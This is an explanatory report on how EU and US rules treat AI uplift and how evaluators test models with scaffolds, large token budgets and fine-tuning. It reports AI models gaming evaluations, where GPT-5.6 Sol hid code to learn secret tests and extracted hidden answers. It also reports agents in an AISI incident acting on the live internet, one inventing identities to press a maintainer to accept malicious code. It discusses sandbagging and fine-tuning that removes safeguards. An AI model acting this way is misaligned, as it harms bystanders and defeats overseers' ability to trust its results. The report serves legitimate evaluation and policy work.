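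The Code also does not specify a baseline for judging whether a model lowers barriers, so the developer can choose one. Marginal risk does count in the security rules, which exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

Developers must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the Code doesn't specify its size. They must also update their reports when there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for releasing the model has been materially undermined. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, and better evaluation methods. Developers who make such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions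 such as when the model's capabilities and the ways people can use it haven't changed.

The report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office, must describe how testers elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when it is fully elicited. An official can then tell a weak model from a dangerous one with good safeguards.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

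The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission uses a third of the original training computation:

Computation used for the modification > (computation used to train the original model) ÷ 3

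If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25. If the original model carries systemic risk and the modifier can't know or estimate its figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so a modifier would typically have to spend more than 33 times as much to reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

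The test measures how much training a modifier did, not what the training covered. The Commission's general principle could still cover a short fine-tune on virology protocols, because the principle refers to a significant change in systemic risk and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a small modifier would have good reason to rely on it.

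A high threshold is defensible because most fine-tuning is harmless, and requiring a systemic-risk assessment for each customised chatbot would cost a lot for little benefit. The Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the systemic risk. That implies it can often foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the Code's elicitation rule gives it a reason to test for them. But if the original provider doesn't fine-tune its model on dangerous subjects when testing it, a modifier can create a more dangerous model that nobody has assessed.

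When someone fine-tunes a model through the original developer's own service, the original developer may count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original developer is the modifier, the fine-tuned version is still the same model under the guidelines, and the developer's existing duties continue.

### Catastrophic risk in California

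The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

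The law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The modified model's total computation includes the original training, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself used or intends to use. I think this excludes a company that adds a small fine-tune to a model it didn't train.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

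- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

For weapons, coverage under the law depends on the quality of the help, not on who receives it. Expert-level help to a novice is covered, but a developer could argue that patient undergraduate-level teaching, which might benefit a beginner most, isn't expert-level assistance. The cyberattack category largely excludes help to novices. If a model teaches an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network and that person directs the attack, the category doesn't apply because there is human oversight. The EU Code would count the same help as lowering the barrier to entry, provided that it enabled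 attacks on a large enough scale.

The law then excludes three kinds of risk. One is lawful activity by the federal government. The other two bear directly on uplift.

The exclusion for public information applies only if the risk comes from information the model outputs, that information is otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, and the public source isn't another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The exclusion for other software applies if a frontier model causes harm in combination with other software but didn't materially contribute to the harm. The table applies both exclusions to invented cases.

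| Invented case | Excluded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a page from a microbiology textbook | Yes | The user could have read the same page in the book |
| A model turns forty public papers into one procedure for the user's equipment | Probably not | The facts are public, but no public source presents them in a similar form |
| A model works out why the user's experiment failed | Usually not | The advice depends on that user's mistake, though a public guide might cover a common one |
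| A model gives information that is otherwise available only from rival chatbots | No | Foundation models don't count as public sources |
| A model inside agent software plans and carries out a cyberattack | No | The harm comes from the model's actions, and its contribution is material |
| A model corrects the spelling in the manual of a program later used in an attack | Yes | The model didn't materially contribute to the harm |

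The public-information exclusion resembles Meta's no-AI baseline. It matters much less for long conversations in which a model adapts its advice to a beginner's problems than for tests that ask for isolated facts, where a model may score high largely by repeating information anyone could look up. For cases in between, the phrase "substantially similar" is open to argument, because a good summary can save a user months of reading without adding new facts.

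The software exclusion removes very little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. A model isn't excluded merely because someone else wrote the scaffold. The exclusion would help a developer whose model played a trivial part in a system where another program did the dangerous work. The difficult cases involve indirect uplift, such as a model that helps a beginner use a specialised biological design program. I would call that a material contribution, but a developer could argue that the design program did the important work.

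California has no equivalent of the Code's elicitation rule. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must follow that framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. A promise to test with the best available scaffolds is therefore enforceable if it appears in the framework, but a promise of "appropriate" testing commits the company to much less. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it decides how to identify a substantial modification.

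New York's RAISE Act began with a narrower test than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. Whether the harm could reasonably have been prevented also mattered. These conditions, which California's definition lacks, would have made many cases of help to novices harder to count, because a person's decision to misuse the model comes between the developer and the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that moved it closer to California's law, so the bill's wording may not match the current law.

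### A modified model, an agent and an untrained user

Suppose Company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols, using 10^24 operations. Company C puts B's version into agent software that searches for papers and checks each step. With C's software, a user with no biology training gets much closer to making a dangerous pathogen than they could have alone. All three companies operate in the EU and California, and A's revenue is above $500 million.

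Under the EU texts, A has to assess the risk because its model was trained with well over 10^25 operations and the Code counts lower barriers for people like this user. Because anyone can fine-tune public weights, A's risk scenarios should include someone doing what B did, and its tests should match that person's abilities. A should also test with agent software like C's if it knows people use similar models that way.

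B used one sixty-seventh of the roughly 6.7 × 10^25 operations that would make it a provider under the Commission's test. C did no training. It may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but it doesn't have to assess the model's systemic risk. If A learns after release that B's version is much more capable in biology, A may have to update its own report, because the Code's grounds for an update include material changes in how people use a model.

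In California, A is again the only company that clearly has to assess the risk. The public-information exclusion probably doesn't apply if the agent diagnoses the user's mistakes, and the software exclusion doesn't apply if A's model does much of the reasoning. But A could comply without fine-tuning its model on laboratory protocols, as long as it doesn't commit to doing so in its framework. B's later release also doesn't clearly require a new report from A, because A didn't deploy the modified version.

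A could also argue that B's training data supplied the dangerous knowledge and that A's model contributed little. That argument is weak if A's model already knew most of the biology and B mainly removed its refusals, but stronger if B taught it something new. A could check this by doing its own fine-tuning before release, but California's law doesn't require that test.

If A had trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations instead, the EU would still presume that the model had high-impact capabilities, but California's frontier-model rules would apply to none of the three companies. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

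## Testing a model with scaffolds and tools

The EU Code requires testers to match the attackers in a developer's own risk scenarios, and OpenAI's framework calls for the best scaffolds available. To turn these instructions into a test, a team has to decide which attacker to imitate, how much to spend and what counts as a success, and any of these decisions can change the score.

### From choosing an attacker to reporting a score

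In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart write that testers usually work out how an AI system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. For example, a hacking challenge on a simulated network stands in for an attack on a real company.

Testers also need to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Attackers need to know the subject both to write good prompts and to judge the answers.

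One set of runs can cover several kinds of attacker if testers record the score at each level of spending. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that scores at the low end indicate what people with few resources could do, and scores at the high end what a well-funded group could do.

Testers next give the model tools and a scaffold. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a step-by-step guide to doing this. METR says the model must at least be able to reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the results, and manage tasks too long for it to process at once. Testers who have several scaffolds or versions of the model should use whichever performs best. METR also calls for basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly.

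The team then sets a budget, which can limit tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), hours, money or the number of attempts. Some limit is unavoidable, but a model that fails only because it ran out of tokens gets the same score of zero as a model that could never have done the task.

Before the real test, the team improves the scaffold on separate practice tasks, because choosing a scaffold by its score on the test tasks would inflate the reported result. Suppose the team instead compared ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 30%, on the same 50 test tasks. If chance affected each score independently, the best of the ten would typically score about 40%.

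METR sorts the failures that turn up in practice by how easily someone could fix them:

- A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, and one small fix works on almost every task. Refusals, crashed tools and instructions cut off by a bug all belong here.
- A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- A "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will submit mistakes.

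Testers fix every spurious failure on the practice tasks and make a serious attempt to fix the other failures. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

They then run the test tasks and read the transcripts of the failures. If a failure is spurious, they fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. Successes need reading too, because a model may have guessed, memorised the answer or cheated. According to METR, failures on easy tasks also suggest poor elicitation, and a practice score far above the test score suggests that the team has fitted its scaffold too closely to the practice tasks.

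The team can also check its procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the procedure can't recover this known ability, it could miss others.

Finally, the team reports the highest result it can defend, along with the uncertainty and the settings used. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one.

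When METR published the guide, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described the recommendations as reasoned guesses. The weak point is sorting the failures, because a tester who works for the developer has a reason to call a failure real and leave it in the score. METR therefore wants outsiders to be able to review the transcripts.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

Attackers can usually try again. The formula behind Meta's rule of ten attempts per hacking challenge works for any number of independent attempts, k, where p is the chance of success on each:

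P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% success rate and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 59 attempts it passes 95%.

Extra attempts can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per run and a 5% success rate, the cost per success is $200.

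The formula is easy to misuse, however, because a 5% average over many tasks can hide very different patterns:

| Invented pattern behind a 5% average | Average after 20 attempts per task |
|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every task | 64% |
| A 10% chance on half of the tasks, none on the rest | 44% |
| Certain success on 5% of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% |

Testers therefore need to repeat each task and count the successes, instead of applying the formula to an overall average. Attempts against a real target may not be independent either. A company that notices the first break-in attempt may block the second, and an agent that has a record of why it failed may do better next time.

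An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. In many hacking challenges, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so success is obvious. There is no such signal when a model writes twenty plans for a laboratory procedure. If each plan has a 5% chance of being correct, a user who can't tell good plans from bad ones and picks one at random has a 5% chance of picking a correct plan, however many the model writes.

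McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how much this signal matters by letting models submit up to 999 answers to the same task. In one condition, each model received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was much smaller on a software engineering benchmark (16.0 points against 12.7), and on three other benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

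Even the scores without feedback overstate how well an attacker would do if they couldn't tell which answers were right, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, though, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A user who can't recognise a right answer may therefore be able to use a model to choose one.

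An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short, separate ones. In this study, short runs helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least in environments that keep the agent's earlier changes, such as a computer it is repairing.

### How much scaffolds and budgets add

Davidson and colleagues called their 2023 measure of post-training enhancements the compute-equivalent gain. If C is the computation used to train the enhanced model, and C′ is what a model without the enhancement would need for the same score, then

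Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, one group fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It answered questions about facts, mathematics and dates better than GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation. The gain was therefore more than 20. Another method generated 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitted the one that a separate checker rated highest. Its gain was more than 26, but each use took 200 times as much computation.

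These figures are now history, and each depends on the family of models used for comparison.

More recent work instead asks how much extra computation at the time of use can replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a tenfold reduction in training computation requires about 25 times as much computation per use (1.4 orders of magnitude). The exchange is uneven because larger models get more out of each token on long, difficult tasks.

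Scaffolds can also produce gains that are hard to predict from the model alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

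AISI's 2026 cyber tests are more relevant to current models. In the March study, about 8% of tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that model follows the doubling pattern, it gains about 5.4 points per doubling and passes 20% at around 14 million tokens. A company whose indicator was a 20% success rate would find the model below or above that threshold depending only on the test's token budget.

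AISI warned that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's with any precision. But when it gave older and newer models the same type of scaffold, the newer ones made better use of large budgets.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, given as the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, the time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In the cyber and software tasks AISI examined, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and these may matter most for a serious attack.

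Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, well past the budgets that testers normally use:

| Benchmark | Top of the usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
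| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a spread almost as wide as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software gains are small because testers already use large budgets for these benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes before the top of the usual range. AISI's own summary reports a larger improvement in software scores, about 25%, because it starts from a lower budget, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

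Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are both question-and-answer tests, but in the table, larger budgets changed scores on only one of them. The table therefore doesn't support a rule that question-and-answer tests need only small budgets and agent tests need large ones. A team testing for help with biological weapons would have to measure how scores change with budget on its own questions.

METR (2026) likewise treats ability as a curve of score against money, time or tokens spent. In a July note, it draws the agent's curve as flattening sooner than a person's on most current tasks, so an agent that beats a human expert on a small budget may lose when both have plenty of time. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown recommends the same kind of curve and wants preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

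The harness can change a model's score even when the model and the tasks stay the same. For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% on a standard harness used for every company's models, and 90% on a harness its developer built to help it keep track of earlier work.

Both scores are legitimate, and the one from the standard harness is better for comparing the model with a rival. But if the tasks measure a dangerous capability, a developer whose framework commits it to testing with the best available scaffold has to use the 90% score.

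### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different figures. METR's usual measure is the 50% horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

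The trouble was cheating. METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
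|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three options are open to reasonable objections. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so its interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with software it never wrote. The choice would be even harder in a hacking test, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill, but breaking the scoring system is different from breaking into the target.

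METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR published it. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

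METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions affect how often a model cheats, so better prompts might reduce cheating. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Lower bounds and well-equipped testers

A genuine success in a test proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure is much weaker evidence of what it can't do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such tests can never establish an upper limit, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have got the best out of a model. Someone may soon build a better scaffold, or a model that has most of the skills for an attack might pick up the missing one from material in its prompt.

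Plotting scores against budget gives some indication of how much of a model's ability the test has missed. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower bound. But a flat curve is ambiguous. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Scores for the oldest and newest of the five models tested on it both levelled off, probably because the oldest had reached the limit of its ability and the newest was already completing most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the scaffold limits the number of turns or does not retain earlier work.

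For misuse, however, testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not find its absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, and some testers do have large advantages. They can use a version of the model without safety filters, fine-tune it for the dangerous task, tell it when it has succeeded, and work without risking arrest. If such a team fails, an amateur would probably fail too, but the team's success doesn't show that an amateur would succeed.

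The strength of this reply depends on which advantage the testers are relying on. A larger budget is a weak advantage when a long run costs less than $60 and token prices keep falling. Access to an unfiltered model is a stronger one, but testers lose it if someone steals the weights, and they never had it if the weights are public. A good team probably has more expertise than amateurs, but it may not have more than a state's hackers, whose abilities are classified. Barnett and Thiergart add that skilled attackers may not use a model at all unless it outperforms them or lets them automate attacks on a large scale.

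A negative result is therefore most convincing when it specifies an attacker, a budget and a time frame. A well-equipped team could reasonably defend the claim that a small group without access to the weights is unlikely to carry out a given attack with the model for under $10,000 in the next six months. The unqualified claim that the model can't carry out the attack is very hard to support.

The reply doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own. It might use abilities that no tester had drawn out, or deliberately do badly in the test. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations can't rule this out. Fine-tuning doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can't write training examples of an attack that nobody has thought of.

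### What realistic tools can cost

A realistic test would seem to need internet access, since attackers have it. AISI used to allow it in its cyber tests, partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. It also switched off the developers' filters to see a model's full ability.

In late July 2026, some of the agents used that access against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 separate actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within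 about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents the connection, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that to the agent they appeared solvable only by going outside the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still behaved this way.

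The incident also affected the measurements. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Those runs weren't independent, so the formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply to them.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. In August, it was adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, along with live monitoring that can block an agent while it works. It also planned to check more carefully that each task could be solved within the rules. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work remaining.

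The new restrictions could lower scores. An agent that can't look up a newly published flaw or download a program may fail where a real attacker's agent would succeed. Testers can copy common tools into the closed network in advance, but only those they expect an agent to use, and an open test can reveal choices they didn't expect. Scores from before and after the change may also not be comparable. If a new model scores lower than an older one, its developer would need to test both under the same restrictions before concluding that the new model is less dangerous.

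## Testing a model after fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights, or who pays for a fine-tuning service, can change the model itself, which a better scaffold or a larger budget does not do. Testers can make similar changes before release, but they do so for several purposes, and readers may not be able to tell which if a report mentions only "fine-tuning".

### Three purposes

One purpose of fine-tuning a model before testing it is to remove refusals. A model that refuses every question about a pathogen scores zero even if it could answer correctly, so testers train it to comply before measuring how well it answers. For this reason, OpenAI calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, and the EU Code calls for testing the version with the fewest safeguards. The basic fine-tuning that Anthropic set as a minimum in 2025 mostly served the same purpose.

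Testers also fine-tune models to add skill. They train the model on virology problems or hacking challenges, and its score can rise because it has learned something. Meta's rule for models that users may be able to fine-tune serves this purpose.

Testers may also want to imitate an outside attacker with a certain budget, data and expertise. An amateur might only remove the model's refusals, while a funded laboratory might also improve its skills. The EU Code's rule about matching misusers and OpenAI's rule that tests should reflect expected access both serve this purpose.

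The purpose of fine-tuning determines when testers can stop. To remove refusals, they train the model until it almost always complies. To add skill, they have to continue until the score levels off, and even then better data might raise it. To imitate an attacker, they stop when the attacker's money or expertise would run out. A low score from a model that no longer refuses suggests that the model lacks the ability now, but doesn't show that teaching it the ability would be expensive.

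### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

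The team made one version that almost never refused. It then trained further versions in biology, giving them a web browser, and in hacking, giving them a command line and a browser. It compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, fine-tuning made a large difference on one test. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of a biological attack, because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives more of the expert scores:

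| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of an attack | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

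Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the rest of the company's own biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Further training raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 points below o3. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The failures were mostly due to general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach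 too early, and more hacking practice did little to fix them.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computers might accept that many attempts, but someone trying to avoid detection on a live system probably wouldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored close to it on most tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

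The first finding depends heavily on protocol debugging. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in protocols. A model can therefore outperform experts on most of the tests and still be rated below High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how OpenAI turned them into a rating. OpenAI did act on 11 of 22 recommendations from outside reviewers, and added training data and a new test for protocol debugging.

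Using o3 as the baseline for gpt-oss has another weakness. If OpenAI had underestimated how dangerous o3 was, it could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model, but it can't do either for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because the team didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and so probably underestimated them. But the baseline changed during the study when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and these models supported the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* criticises this kind of comparison as "a moving target". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small steps could eventually reach High or Critical capability.

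Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a narrower study. The company fine-tuned its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests for weapons and cyberattacks. It found no new uplift and results comparable to those of existing open models. Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals. The result is good evidence that Inkling's refusals were not hiding a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence about what a team with biology data could add. Thinking Machines also accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

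### When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail a test it could pass, either because ordinary prompts don't bring out the ability or because the model does badly on purpose. Researchers can't easily measure how often fine-tuning would expose such abilities, because they don't know which abilities are hidden.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoided this problem by using models with abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden behind a password. The researchers then tried to recover those abilities without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only a limited part of the subject.

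When they had no demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. This also worked in many cases, but less reliably. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so there is little to reward if the model almost never produces a good one. It also requires someone who can judge the answers, and laboratory plans are much harder to judge than solutions to hacking challenges. The 2024 researchers warned that natural failures may also differ from a password lock.

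*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a little fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models refuse requests or forget hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning is much less effective on models that never saw the hazardous material during their main training. So if a small amount of fine-tuning restores an ability, the model probably had it all along.

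Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks dangerous capabilities either. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it through a search tool. Tests of a filtered model after fine-tuning should therefore include search, or they will miss the easiest way to supply the information that was filtered out.

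Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so hidden abilities matter more now than they did in 2024. The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning can reveal these abilities if testers have good demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence for models that might surpass the people writing the demonstrations.

### What changes when the weights are public

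If a company discovers that it underestimated a closed model, it can add filters, suspend accounts or take the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies people have downloaded, or see how people use them.

Improvements also accumulate, because someone can add next year's scaffold or training data to this year's weights and publish the result for others to build on. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources similar to a developer's own. Only the last two groups could make the most demanding changes, but they can share the modified model with everyone else. Running a modified copy takes far less equipment than making one, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

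The threat model in OpenAI's study excluded attackers who build on weights that someone else has already retrained and published. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes the weights, which an attacker could then build on.

Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed one. This makes sense when testing the released version, because the lower threshold allows for what fine-tuning will add. If testers have already fine-tuned the model, lowering the threshold by the same amount would count that gain twice. A smaller reduction could still be justified, because public weights reach more people and later improvements will add to the capability measured.

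A closed model also needs testing after fine-tuning if its developer sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Restricting the weights does make mistakes easier to correct. Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service, notes that a provider can monitor customers and revoke their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users of open models will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

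Developers can also release weights in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives testers more time and evidence, but developers still can't undo the publication of the full weights.

### How far open models lag

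If open models reach each level of ability some months after closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the delay by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well:

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
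| GLM-5.2 | Simulated corporate network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
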